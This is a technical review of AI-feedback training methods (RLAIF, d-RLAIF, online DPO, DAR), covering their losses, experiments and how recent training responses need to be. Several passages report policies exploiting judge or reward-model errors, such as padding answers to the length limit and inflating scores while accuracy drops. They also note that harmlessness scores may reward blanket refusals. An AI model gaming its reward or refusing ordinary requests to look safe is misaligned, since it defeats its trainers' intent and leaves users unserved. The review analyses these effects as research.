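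Correcting for length matters most for summaries. RLAIF summaries averaged 164 characters and SFT summaries 132, and raters often prefer longer text. The researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two lengths, and used its prediction for summaries of equal length. This lowers RLAIF's win rate over SFT from 71% to 59%, so more than half of its apparent gain over an even split was associated with length. The corrected figure could be too low, since a longer summary can be better because it covers more of the post. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither RLAIF nor RLHF improved meaningfully on the starting model after the correction.

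The tie between RLAIF and RLHF is better supported. Their summaries were almost the same length (164 and 161 characters), and both policies started from the same model. Reading the summaries showed small differences. RLHF sometimes invented plausible details, such as the writer's age, where RLAIF did not, and RLAIF produced more run-on sentences. A blind comparison of 70 examples found no significant difference in quality. Training a reward model on both human and AI labels didn't beat training it on human labels alone.

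RLAIF's lead on harmlessness was statistically significant but is harder to interpret. The raters recorded only whether a response was harmful, so a policy that refused every request would have scored 100%.

The AI-trained reward models also agreed with held-out human labels less often than the human-trained ones on all three tasks: 74.2% against 79.3% on summaries, 67.8% against 76.0% on helpfulness and 69.7% against 72.1% on harmlessness. This test favours the human-trained models, because their training labels came from the same source as the test labels. A reward model's accuracy also seems to be a poor guide to how good the resulting policy will be. When Lee and colleagues compared two sets of AI labels for summaries, the set that gave the more accurate reward model (77.9% against 74.2%) gave the worse policy, which raters preferred only 41% of the time.

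Lee and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with a smaller judge, PaLM 2 Extra-Small, which is the same size as the policy. It agreed with people far less often than the large judge did, but raters still preferred the resulting policy to SFT 68% of the time, not significantly below the 71% for the large judge. After length correction, both figures are 59%.

A reward model can average out some of a judge's noise, which may be part of the explanation. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the content of the responses, a reward model trained on tens of thousands of labels can still learn which responses are better, but consistent errors don't average out.

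### Direct scores in place of a reward model

One way to fix a stale reward model is to keep training new ones on the latest policy's responses, but this takes a lot of time. d-RLAIF removes the reward model. During reinforcement learning, the judge rates each new response from 1 to 10, and that rating is the reward.

The rating is an average over the judge's token probabilities. The procedure takes the probability of each score from 1 to 10, rescales the ten so that they add up to one, and computes

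s(y | x) = Σ i · P(i | y, x), for i from 1 to 10

It then maps s to the range from −1 to 1. With a linear mapping, the reward is r = (s − 5.5) / 4.5.

Suppose the judge gives a score of 6 a probability of 18%, 7 a probability of 45% and 8 a probability of 27%, with the other 10% on tokens that aren't scores. Rescaling the three probabilities to add up to 100% gives 20%, 50% and 30%. The average score is 0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.1, and the reward is 1.6 / 4.5, or about 0.36. A second response with an average score of 6.9 gets a reward of about 0.31.

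A gap that small can still have a large effect. If β is 0.05, as in the standard runs, the odds of producing the first response rather than the second are e^(0.044 × 19), or about 2.3, times as high under the optimal policy as under the SFT model. The judge would have given both responses a 7 if it had to pick one number, so the policy is learning from small differences in the judge's probabilities, whether or not they reflect a difference in quality.

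Lee and colleagues tested d-RLAIF on summarization with PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the judge. Raters preferred d-RLAIF's summaries to SFT's 74% of the time, or 65% after correcting for length. They preferred them 60% of the time, or 56% after correction, to summaries from the same-size RLAIF policy, which had learned from the same judge through a reward model.

The researchers suggest that d-RLAIF did better because its reward came directly from the judge, without distortion from a reward model, and because that reward couldn't go stale. Their experiment doesn't separate these explanations or rule out a third, the judge's position bias. The judge compared pairs of responses in standard RLAIF but scored them one at a time in d-RLAIF. Because this small judge had a strong position bias, averaging over the two orders would have turned many of its comparison labels into near-ties. Scoring one response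 at a time avoids this problem, so some of d-RLAIF's advantage may be specific to judges with strong position bias.

*ARES* (2024), a method for training models to reason about images and text, also uses direct scores to avoid a reward model that fails on unfamiliar outputs. GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus scores each sentence of the model's reasoning between 0 and 1. An off-the-shelf judge has the advantage of not being fitted to an earlier policy's responses. It can still misjudge a strange response, and because the policy trains directly on its scores, any response it overrates gets too high a reward.

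For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint. The judge was prompted to rate helpfulness and honesty, and the policy learned only from those ratings. Raters preferred the trained policy to its starting point 66% of the time.

A model can teach itself by rating its own responses because its responses to one prompt vary in quality, and it only has to recognise the better ones for training to make them more common. *Position* (2026), which discusses training models for self-consistency, states that good behaviour must be easier to verify than to generate. Where it isn't, the ratings carry little information. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) also warns that purely self-generated signals are often unstable and prone to drift.

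### Was the gain from feedback or from a better teacher?

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), at Stanford and the Toyota Research Institute, argued in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that the use of a stronger model for feedback could explain many RLAIF results more simply. They noticed that developers often fine-tuned a model on answers from GPT-3.5 and then improved it with feedback from GPT-4, so the second stage introduced a stronger model as well as a new training method. Perhaps the developers could have fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers and skipped the feedback.

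To test this, the researchers trained every model on the same single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. In the feedback condition, they fine-tuned a base model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. For the other 90%, GPT-4 chose between an answer from GPT-3.5 and one from the fine-tuned model, and they trained the fine-tuned model further on these choices with DPO. In the alternative condition, they fine-tuned the base model on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. They evaluated the models with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model.

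GPT-4's feedback raised the win rate by more than 10 points for every base model except Llama 7B, which gained much less. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers worked as well as or better than the feedback for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers for fine-tuning and the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Claude in place of GPT-4.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a toy problem that has 100 actions, ranked from worst to best. A teacher's choices centre on the 80th percentile, and a student's on the 40th. Copying 500,000 of the teacher's choices gives the student a higher average reward than learning from 500,000 labelled pairs of its own choices, even though the labels are perfect. The student's pairs contain hardly any good actions for the labels to reinforce.

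The toy problem shows a limit of collecting feedback only once, from the starting policy. If the student acted again and got new labels after each update, it would choose higher-ranked actions, so later pairs would contain better ones. The main experiments share this limit because they used offline DPO.

For the conference version of the paper, Sharma and colleagues added a test with on-policy responses. They trained a reward model on GPT-4's labels and used it to train Mistral 7B with PPO. The best of five configurations gained 3.4 points over the SFT model, while DPO had gained 14.4 points and fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers had gained about 20.

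The researchers suspect that their limited computing budget held PPO back, so this result may not reflect a weakness in on-policy training itself. The reward model may also have been poorly suited to PPO. Every pair in its training data compared an answer from GPT-3.5 with one from the fine-tuned Mistral, so the model could have reached its 84% accuracy partly by recognising GPT-3.5's style. Recognising that style is much less useful during PPO, when Mistral writes every response.

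The researchers point out that using GPT-4 for both the feedback and the evaluation should have favoured the feedback condition, since it trained directly on the evaluator's preferences. But judges can also favour text like their own, which would help a model trained to imitate GPT-4. No human raters took part, so it is unclear which condition benefited more from the choice of evaluator.

### How far the objection reaches

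The objection does apply to the best-known number in Lee and colleagues' paper, the 71% win rate on summaries. The SFT model had learned from Reddit summaries weak enough that raters preferred RLAIF's output to them 79% of the time, and the judge, PaLM 2 Large, was much stronger than the policy. Lee and colleagues didn't fine-tune the policy on summaries written by PaLM 2 Large, so their results don't show whether that would have worked as well. The objection doesn't affect the tie with RLHF, because both policies started from the same SFT model.

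The same-size experiment is stronger evidence for feedback, but it doesn't rule out the objection. The judge was a general instruction-following model, while the policy was a specialist trained on Reddit summaries. The judge might have been able to write better summaries than the policy, in which case training the policy to copy them could also have worked.

Copying a better model can't explain the dialogue result, because the judge and the starting policy were the same model. Fine-tuning a model on random samples of its own answers should, on average, leave it unchanged, because the samples follow the distribution it already has. The 66% win rate must have come from the judge's ratings, from the raters' preference for a side effect of training (such as a change in length), or from both.

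Constitutional AI contains something close to the control that Sharma and colleagues wanted. It first used supervised fine-tuning on improved answers, then reinforcement learning, which made the model clearly more harmless. The improved answers and the feedback both came from the researchers' own family of models, so a much stronger judge can't explain the gain from reinforcement learning. Harmlessness is also a different kind of goal from instruction following, which Sharma and colleagues measured, and they accept that AI feedback can be a cheap way to train for safe behaviour.

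Later work has not settled the question. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) still lists the weak-teacher objection among the main criticisms of RLAIF, but *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that preference training can improve a model even when the preferred responses are weak.

*Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues at Ant Group, 2025) comes closest to repeating Lee and colleagues' dialogue experiment with a newer model. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to answer medical questions from HealthBench, a benchmark in which physicians wrote the criteria for a good answer. A judge checked each response against its criteria, and the reward was the share of points earned. The researchers trained the model on 4,000 easier questions and tested it on 1,000 harder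 ones, using GPT-4.1 as the final grader.

| Model | Score on the harder questions |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.147 |
| Trained with the original Qwen3-32B as a fixed judge | 0.446 |
| Trained with the current policy as its own judge | 0.500 |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 0.462 |

The judge was no stronger than the model in training, yet the score tripled. Ye and colleagues also tested the policy itself as a judge after training it with the fixed judge, and its agreement with physicians had risen slightly, from 0.670 to 0.675. When they fine-tuned the model on the benchmark's ideal answers, its score under a different grader fell from 0.199 to almost zero. This wasn't a fair test of Sharma and colleagues' alternative, because the ideal answers came without any reasoning, which probably caused much of the drop.

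The judge was also lenient, giving the untrained model's answers 0.288, about twice the score GPT-4.1 gave them. This did limited harm because the training algorithm compares each response only with others to the same prompt, so any bonus the judge adds to all of them cancels out. But the policy can learn to exploit mistakes that favour one response over another. Its answers grew until they hit the length limit, and they became less concise and harder to read.

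The judge graded each answer against physicians' criteria, so this was not pure self-improvement. Checking a response against expert criteria is far easier than writing a good medical answer, which makes the task unusually well suited to AI feedback. Adding 1,000 examples of grading by GPT-4.1, a stronger model, improved the results for Qwen3-8B but not for the larger Qwen3-32B.

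## Online AI feedback: labelling fresh responses at every training step

d-RLAIF removes the reward model but still needs reinforcement learning. Online AI feedback (OAIF), which Guo and colleagues introduced, needs neither, because DPO or a similar loss turns the judge's choice between two new responses directly into an update.

### The algorithm

OAIF requires a set of prompts, an SFT model, an AI judge and a loss for preference pairs. It uses no stored responses. The policy begins as a copy of the SFT model, and each training step has four parts:

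1. Draw a prompt x from the set.
2. Sample two responses, y₁ and y₂, from the current policy.
3. Have the judge compare them in both orders and average the results. The response it prefers becomes the winner, y_w, and the other the loser, y_l.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss for this pair and update the policy.

The next step samples from the updated policy, so the responses are always on-policy. The reference policy remains the original SFT model. Guo and colleagues ran each step on 128 prompts and sampled at a temperature of 0.9, which makes the responses fairly random. Some randomness is necessary because comparing two identical responses yields no preference for the policy to learn from.

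### Three losses

Guo and colleagues tried DPO and two related losses, identity preference optimisation (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). All three depend on the same quantity:

h = log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))

This measures how far training has shifted the log-odds towards the winner. It is zero at the start, when the policy and the reference policy are the same. The table gives each loss, the β that Guo and colleagues used, and the value of the loss before training and after a shift of 5.

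| Loss | Formula | β | Value at h = 0 | Value at h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βh) | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| IPO | (h − 1/(2β))² | 1.0 | 0.25 | 20.25 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − βh) | 0.002 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The DPO loss keeps falling as h grows, so training always pushes the winner and loser further apart, though less and less strongly. The IPO loss is instead lowest at a target value of h, which is 0.5 when β = 1. At that value, the odds of the winner over the loser are about 1.65 times what they were under the reference policy. If h goes above the target, the loss rises again and training pushes h back down.

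The gradient of the SLiC loss with respect to h is constant until h reaches 1/β, then drops to zero. With β = 0.002 the threshold is 500, which a policy is very unlikely to reach on short summaries. Below the threshold, the gradient of the SLiC loss doesn't depend on the reference policy. In these runs, probably only the low learning rate and the limited number of steps kept the SLiC policy close to the SFT model.

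### The stop-gradient

In offline DPO, the policy's parameters θ affect only the loss, because the responses are fixed. In OAIF they also affect which responses the policy writes. The derivative of the average loss ℓ therefore has two terms:

E[∇ℓ] + E[ℓ · ∇ log(π_θ(y₁ | x) · π_θ(y₂ | x))]

OAIF uses only E[∇ℓ]. A stop-gradient in the training code treats the sampled responses and the judge's labels as constants, so each update is an ordinary DPO update on a newly sampled pair.

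The omitted term would make the policy less likely to write pairs with a high loss, which are typically the pairs it ranks differently from the judge. The policy could lower its average loss this way without writing better responses.

REINFORCE, the policy gradient algorithm Lee and colleagues used for RLAIF, instead treats the reward as a constant and differentiates the probability of sampling each response. On average, this gives the true gradient of the expected reward. OAIF with DPO lacks this property, and *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that there is no theoretical guarantee of how much the expected reward rises when the DPO loss falls.

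The two kinds of update are still closely related. At the first step h is zero for every pair, so the gradient of the DPO loss is

−(β/2) · (∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x))

Apart from a constant factor, this is the REINFORCE update with a reward of 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Averaged over many pairs, it raises the policy's chance of beating a frozen copy of itself. Later in training, DPO gives less weight to pairs with a large h, so its update no longer exactly matches the REINFORCE update.

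For IPO it stays exact. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, proved that the average online IPO update points in the direction that increases

P(y ≻ y′) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where y comes from the policy in training and y′ from a frozen copy of it. This result depends on the stop-gradient. Training can settle only at a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy can improve on when playing against it, once the KL penalties are counted.

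Online DPO does not share this equivalence. But Calandriello and colleagues showed that if the judge's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the average online DPO update is zero at the RLHF solution. In that case, online DPO could settle on the policy RLHF aims for.

*SAIL* (2024) argues that the omitted term matters because most online methods ignore how the responses depend on the policy, which causes a distribution shift. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives SAIL's objective as the average online DPO loss with its sign reversed, with the policy appearing in both the sampling and the loss. Maximising this objective also favours pairs that the policy already ranks correctly, so it isn't obvious that including the omitted term leads to better responses.

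The choice of loss can matter too. Calandriello and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarise news articles, using a separately trained preference model to label fresh pairs of summaries. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the online IPO model's summaries beat the online DPO model's 61% of the time, and the online DPO model's beat those of a policy-gradient method 73% of the time. The second result is less reliable because, for every other method, the researchers had chosen the version of the model that won most often against the policy-gradient model.

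They also used soft labels, which Guo and colleagues did not. If the preference model gave y₁ a probability p of being better, the loss counted y₁ as the winner with weight p and y₂ as the winner with weight 1 − p. A near-tie therefore has almost no effect at the start of training.

### The original experiments

Guo and colleagues used PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the policy and PaLM 2 Large as the judge, both now several generations old. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers and giving harmless ones. For comparison, they trained offline DPO models on existing human-labelled response pairs.

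In automatic evaluation by Gemini Pro, offline DPO improved quickly on summaries but got sharply worse after about 3,500 steps. Online DPO kept improving and overtook it after about 4,000 steps. Three people then compared responses from the best version of each model, scoring each response from 1 to 5.

| Task | Online DPO preferred | Tie | Offline DPO preferred | Average score, online | Average score, offline |
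|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

The percentages for summaries match 58 wins, 26 ties and 7 losses out of 91. If that was the whole sample, it was small, but chance would still be very unlikely to produce such a lopsided result. Raters also preferred summaries from online training with the other loss functions, by 64.8% to 3.7% over offline training for IPO and by 71.4% to 1.6% for SLiC.

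Raters also compared four summaries at once, from online DPO, offline DPO, RLAIF and RLHF. They chose online DPO's summary 58% of the time, offline DPO's 7%, RLHF's 6% and RLAIF's 3%. The other 26% were ties.

Online DPO wrote noticeably longer summaries, which could have raised its scores. When Guo and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, online DPO still scored highest, so length doesn't explain its whole lead. This comparison doesn't show how much of the 58% would remain after correcting for length.

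### Fresh responses or a stronger judge?

Online DPO used newer data than offline DPO, and its labels came from a model much larger than the policy rather than from humans. Guo and colleagues tested the effect of the judge by repeating the summary experiment with smaller judges. The table shows how often Gemini Pro preferred online DPO to each alternative.

| Judge for online DPO | Against SFT | Against offline DPO | Against RLAIF | Against RLHF |
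|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 82.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 50.4% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 86.9% | 46.7% | 52.5% | 63.9% |
| PaLM 2 Large | 95.2% | 82.1% | 82.4% | 87.5% |

Every model in the first column learned from fresh responses, so the rise from 35.8% to 82.1% against offline DPO must come from the judge. With a judge the same size as the policy, online DPO lost to offline DPO. The headline result therefore combines the benefits of fresh data and of learning from a stronger model. Sharma and colleagues raised the same objection to earlier work on RLAIF.

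PaLM 2 Extra-Small was the weakest judge in Lee and colleagues' tests, so online DPO had new responses with poor labels, while offline DPO had old responses with human labels. The comparison therefore doesn't show that fresh data are useless. A cleaner test would train offline DPO on a fixed set of pairs labelled by PaLM 2 Large and compare the result with online DPO.

The human ratings also showed a smaller difference than Gemini Pro's judgements did. People gave the model trained with the smallest judge an average of 3.41, close to the 3.46 for offline DPO and 3.38 for RLHF, whereas Gemini Pro chose the offline DPO response nearly two thirds of the time. The model trained with the large judge scored 3.95, so judge size had a clear effect on the human ratings too.

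The comparison with RLAIF is better evidence for direct, fresh labels, because both methods used PaLM 2 Large as the judge. Online DPO beat RLAIF 82.4% of the time. Some of this lead may come from using DPO rather than reinforcement learning, since online DPO still beat RLAIF when its labels came from RLAIF's reward model.

Guo and colleagues also tried a judge that was weaker than the policy. They trained PaLM 2 Small on helpfulness with labels from PaLM 2 Extra-Small, and Gemini Pro preferred the result to offline DPO 59.4% of the time. A stronger teacher can't explain this, but longer answers could partly explain it, because the automatic win rates weren't corrected for length. With labels from PaLM 2 Large, the figure rose to 89.3%. In self-rewarding models, the policy judges its own responses.

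### Controlling the policy through the judge's prompt

Changing what a reward model favours usually requires new labels and another round of training. With OAIF, developers can edit the judge's prompt instead. Guo and colleagues demonstrated this by training three models on the helpfulness task, each with a different judge prompt. For the first, they told the judge to look only for helpful and honest answers. For the second, they added that the shorter answer should win when two were similar in quality. For the third, they told the judge to look for answers that were helpful and very short.

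| Model | Average length | Average human score |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | About 120 tokens | 4.08 |
| Helpful and short | About 90 tokens | 3.72 |
| Helpful and very short | About 40 tokens | 3.26 |
| SFT, for comparison | – | 3.19 |

The instructions worked, but they reduced the gain over SFT. The "short" model kept about 60% of the original gain, and the "very short" model kept only 8%, a lead of 0.07 points that could be noise.

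Much of OAIF's gain in helpfulness may have come from writing longer responses. But a very short answer can leave out something the user needs, so the experiment can't show whether raters simply liked length or the longer answers were more useful.

Length is also easy to control because a judge can easily assess it. The experiment is weaker evidence that a prompt can steer a policy towards qualities that are harder to assess, such as impartiality, which Guo and colleagues suggest as a possible extension.

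### Direct Advantage Regression

In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had the judge score each fresh response, as in d-RLAIF, instead of comparing two. Their method, DAR, uses these scores in a weighted form of supervised fine-tuning, without a reinforcement learning algorithm or a value model.

DAR looks for a policy that maximises

E[A(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) − γ · KL(π_θ ‖ π_t)

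Here π_t is the policy that wrote the current batch of responses. A is the advantage, the amount by which a response's score exceeds the average for its prompt. As in RLHF, β penalises departures from the reference policy. The other coefficient, γ, penalises large changes in a single round. (The paper calls these coefficients α and β.)

This objective has an exact solution, much like the one behind DPO. To move the policy towards it, DAR fine-tunes on the policy's own responses and gives each one the weight

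w = (π_ref(y | x) / π_t(y | x))^(β/(β+γ)) · exp(A / (β+γ))

The exponential raises the weight of responses with above-average scores, while the ratio lowers the weight of responses that have become much more likely than under the reference policy.

The method samples four responses to each prompt, has the judge score them, and subtracts their average score from each to get the advantages. It then rescales the advantages across the batch to have a standard deviation of 1, calculates the weights from them, and caps the weights at 20. The loss for each response is −w · log π_θ(y | x), which is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss multiplied by the response's weight w.

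Suppose the four scores are 8, 7, 6 and 5, and rescaling leaves the advantages unchanged at 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. In the main experiments β + γ was 0.05, so the exponential for the response that scored 7 is e^(0.5/0.05) = e^10, or about 22,000. The cap reduces this to 20. The exponential for the response that scored 8 is also capped at 20, and those for the other two are close to zero.

With these settings, any response more than 0.15 standard deviations above the average reaches the cap, unless the ratio lowers its weight. DAR therefore comes close to imitating every above-average response equally. He and colleagues designed DAR to use the finer detail in the judge's scores, but the cap discards much of it. In the example, a pairwise comparison would have recorded that the first response was better than the second, while DAR treats them the same.

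### How DAR compared with OAIF

To test DAR, He and colleagues repeated OAIF with newer, open models. They trained Qwen2-7B on the same three tasks as the original experiments, with Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge. GPT-4-Turbo then compared each trained model with its starting point. The table shows the win rates, with average response lengths (in characters) in brackets.

| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
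|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO, human labels | 67.2% (160) | 81.3% (275) | 77.9% (115) |
| Online DPO, AI comparisons | 78.5% (207) | 89.8% (654) | 83.6% (45) |
| RLOO, AI scores | 80.2% (162) | 88.3% (379) | 84.6% (49) |
| Fine-tuning on the best of four | 98.1% (409) | 88.3% (502) | 84.4% (51) |
| DAR, AI scores | 98.3% (250) | 92.7% (362) | 85.8% (51) |

RLOO is a simple reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. "Fine-tuning on the best of four" trained the policy only on the highest-scoring of its four responses.

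Online DPO beat offline DPO on all three tasks, as in the original experiments, but its win rate against the starting model was only about 6 to 11 points higher than offline DPO's. The judge was again about ten times the size of the policy, and offline DPO again used human labels, so the replication can't separate the effect of fresh data from that of a stronger judge either.

The win rates also had no correction for length. Online DPO's helpful answers were more than twice as long as offline DPO's. On harmlessness, its answers shrank to 45 characters, so many may have been refusals, which are harmless but not useful.

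DAR had the highest win rate on every task. It led online DPO by only 2–3 points on helpfulness and harmlessness, but its answers on the helpfulness task were much shorter. On summaries it led by 20 points, though fine-tuning on the best of four responses did almost as well. The large gain on summaries probably came from imitating high-scoring responses, which DAR and this fine-tuning both do, rather than from DAR's particular weights.

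Methods that learned from scores also needed only a fifth to a third as many judge labels as methods that learned from comparisons. He and colleagues take this as evidence that scores carry more information. But the score-based methods DAR and RLOO used twice the learning rate of online DPO, which may partly explain why they needed fewer labels.

The judges' scores also agreed with human preferences more often than their comparisons did. With Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge, agreement was 75.0% for scores and 71.4% for comparisons on summaries, and 73.9% and 67.2% on harmlessness. Position bias seems to explain much of this gap. When the model compared summaries, it agreed with people 85% of the time if the response they preferred came second, but only 58% if it came first. He et al. averaged the agreement rates for the two orders, whereas OAIF averages the judge's probabilities before choosing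 a winner, which can recover some of the lost accuracy.

When a reward model trained on human preferences replaced the AI judge, DAR's lead over RLOO on MT-Bench was no larger than the variation between runs.

### Tests with newer models

*Random Is Hard to Beat* used judges from the GPT-5 family to label fresh pairs at each round of online DPO. The gains on general instructions were modest. Qwen2.5-7B beat its SFT starting point 54.7% of the time with GPT-5 as the judge, 58.1% with GPT-5-mini and 53.4% with GPT-5-nano. Each judge also evaluated the model it had trained, so the win rates are probably inflated and can't be compared to find which judge's labels trained the best model.

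The gains were larger on harmlessness. With GPT-5-mini as both judge and evaluator, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 1.7B each beat their starting points about 85% of the time, and Gemma 2B did so 69% of the time. Average accuracy on general benchmarks changed by less than half a point in all these runs.

The small gains on general instructions may be partly due to short training. The runs used 40,000 pairs (625 steps of 64), far fewer than Guo and colleagues needed to see a clear change in behaviour. They also updated only a small set of added weights. There was no offline DPO model for comparison, so these results show that online feedback can work with newer models, but not that it works better than offline feedback.

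Fresh responses don't protect a policy from a bad labeller. When *Random Is Hard to Beat* replaced the GPT-5 judges with a weak reward model, Qwen3 1.7B reached a 98% win rate on harmlessness as scored by that reward model, but Qwen's benchmark accuracy fell by 5 points.

Much recent work called "online DPO" uses a reward model rather than an AI judge. For example, in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a version of Llama 3.1 8B writes 16 responses to each prompt and a reward model scores them. The model trained on the resulting pairs then writes the responses for the next round.

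*CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) found no benefit from online training for EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model tested on seven Danish tasks. Offline DPO, using pairs of responses the model wrote once, before training, raised the average score by about 0.6 points. Online DPO with the same reward model left the average within 0.2 points of its starting value.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that online training creates a feedback loop where the policy learns to produce whatever the reward model overvalues. But the gap between the online and offline methods is small, and the tasks mostly tested knowledge and language understanding, which preference training isn't mainly meant to improve. The offline method also had more responses to choose from, with 64 per prompt compared to 16 for the online method.

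Their offline data also differed from those in the original OAIF experiments, because the policy's starting model had written every response. This removes the initial distribution shift and leaves only the gradual one. In separate tests, replacing these responses with ones from other models reduced the benefit.

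## How recent the training responses must be

OAIF has the policy write new responses before every update, so the hardware that trains the policy may sit idle while it waits. Developers can avoid much of this waiting by having a copy of the policy write the responses and refreshing that copy only every few updates. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, researchers at Meta and New York University call the number of updates between refreshes the synchronisation interval, s. Training is fully online when s = 1 and semi-online at larger finite values. When s = ∞, the copy never changes, so the starting model writes every response and training is offline.

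When responses are refreshed every s = 10 updates, the first update after a refresh uses responses from the current policy, and the tenth uses responses from a policy nine updates old. The average age is (s − 1)/2, or 4.5 updates. An AI judge's label doesn't become less accurate as the response ages, but the policy may no longer write such responses, so training on the label may correct a mistake the policy has stopped making.

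### Online and offline training at equal divergence

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, a Google DeepMind paper, tested several explanations for the advantage of online training. Its experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, with at most 11 billion parameters, but avoided a problem in the OAIF experiments, where the online policy also had a stronger teacher.

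The experiments used four sets of preference pairs, covering summaries, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and Chatbot Arena conversations. An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled every pair in place of human raters. Offline training fitted a policy to these pairs with the IPO loss. Online training first fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs, then used it to label fresh responses and trained the policy on those with the same loss. Both methods therefore got all their preference information from the same labelled pairs.

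The researchers compared policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. As the divergence grew, policies from both online and offline training first improved and then got worse, because they were exploiting errors in their training signal. Online training generally did better at a given divergence and reached a higher peak on all four tasks. They tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, which should have favoured offline training.

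| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more kinds of response | Save all the pairs from an online run, shuffle them, and train offline on them | Little better than ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The offline responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the finished online policy | Only slightly better than the SFT model |
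| The loss is at fault because it contrasts a winner with a loser | Fine-tune on the winners only | Online training still generally ahead, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The policy is too small | Repeat with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly but remained |

The shuffling test is the most informative. When the researchers replayed the saved pairs in their original order, they reproduced the online run, because the same starting model saw the same data. Shuffling kept every response and label but separated each pair from the stage of training that produced it. A little shuffling did no harm, but a lot clearly lowered performance. This suggests that responses should be recent but needn't come from the latest policy.

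When the researchers fine-tuned only on winning responses, shuffled data worked about as well as online training. The recency of responses therefore seems to matter more for losses such as IPO and DPO, which also lower the probability of a losing response. The policy learns little when training lowers the probability of a response it would never write.

The same reasoning may explain why the finished online policy's responses, though excellent, were poor training data. They were very different from anything the SFT model would produce. Offline training worked better on pairs with one response from the SFT model and one from a partly trained policy.

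Offline training improved the policy's ability to classify pairs. Offline policies ranked 60–70% of the pairs in the dataset correctly, compared with about 50% or slightly less for online policies, but the online policies wrote better responses. Among the offline runs, ranking accuracy barely correlated with response quality. Razin and colleagues' Hamiltonian-cycle experiment showed a more extreme mismatch between ranking and writing.

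The experiment also shows a reward model going stale. It used a preference model, which compares two responses instead of scoring one, and the model's accuracy on the online policy's responses fell as the policy moved away from the original pairs. The researchers think this partly explains why online training eventually got worse too.

### Refreshing every 5, 10 or 100 updates

The Meta and NYU researchers varied s directly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on chat prompts and, separately, on mathematics problems. For chat, the reward model Athene-RM-8B scored several responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed the preference pair. For mathematics, a program compared each final answer with the known one, and the researchers paired a randomly chosen correct response with an incorrect one. They skipped a problem if the responses were all correct or all incorrect.

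These experiments are indirect evidence about AI feedback because the rewards didn't come from a prompted AI judge. But the reward source was the same at every s, so a better source can't explain the differences between the DPO runs. The starting model also wrote the offline responses, so the only distribution shift was the gradual one during training.

For comparison, the researchers included group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method based on PPO. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The table includes results from two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and two mathematics tests. The AlpacaEval results are length-controlled win rates, which adjust for differences in response length, and the mathematics results are accuracies.

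| Method | s | AlpacaEval (GPT-4-1106 as judge) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o as judge) | Math500 | NuminaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 27.3% | 27.8 | 47.4% | 33.9% |
| Offline DPO | ∞ | 53.2% | 38.2 | 53.7% | 36.4% |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | – | – | 58.9% | 39.3% |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 81.6% | 43.0 | 57.2% | 39.4% |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | 78.7% | 49.8 | – | – |
| Online DPO | 1 | 83.1% | 50.4 | 58.7% | 39.6% |
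| GRPO | 1 | 75.2% | 54.3 | 58.1% | 38.8% |

On AlpacaEval, refreshing the training responses every ten updates (s = 10) kept 95% of online DPO's lead over offline DPO. On mathematics, even s = 100 caused no measurable loss. When GPT-4o judged AlpacaEval instead, all the trained models scored lower, but the pattern was the same: 39.4% for offline DPO, 61.1% at s = 10, 62.8% for online DPO and 59.1% for GRPO.

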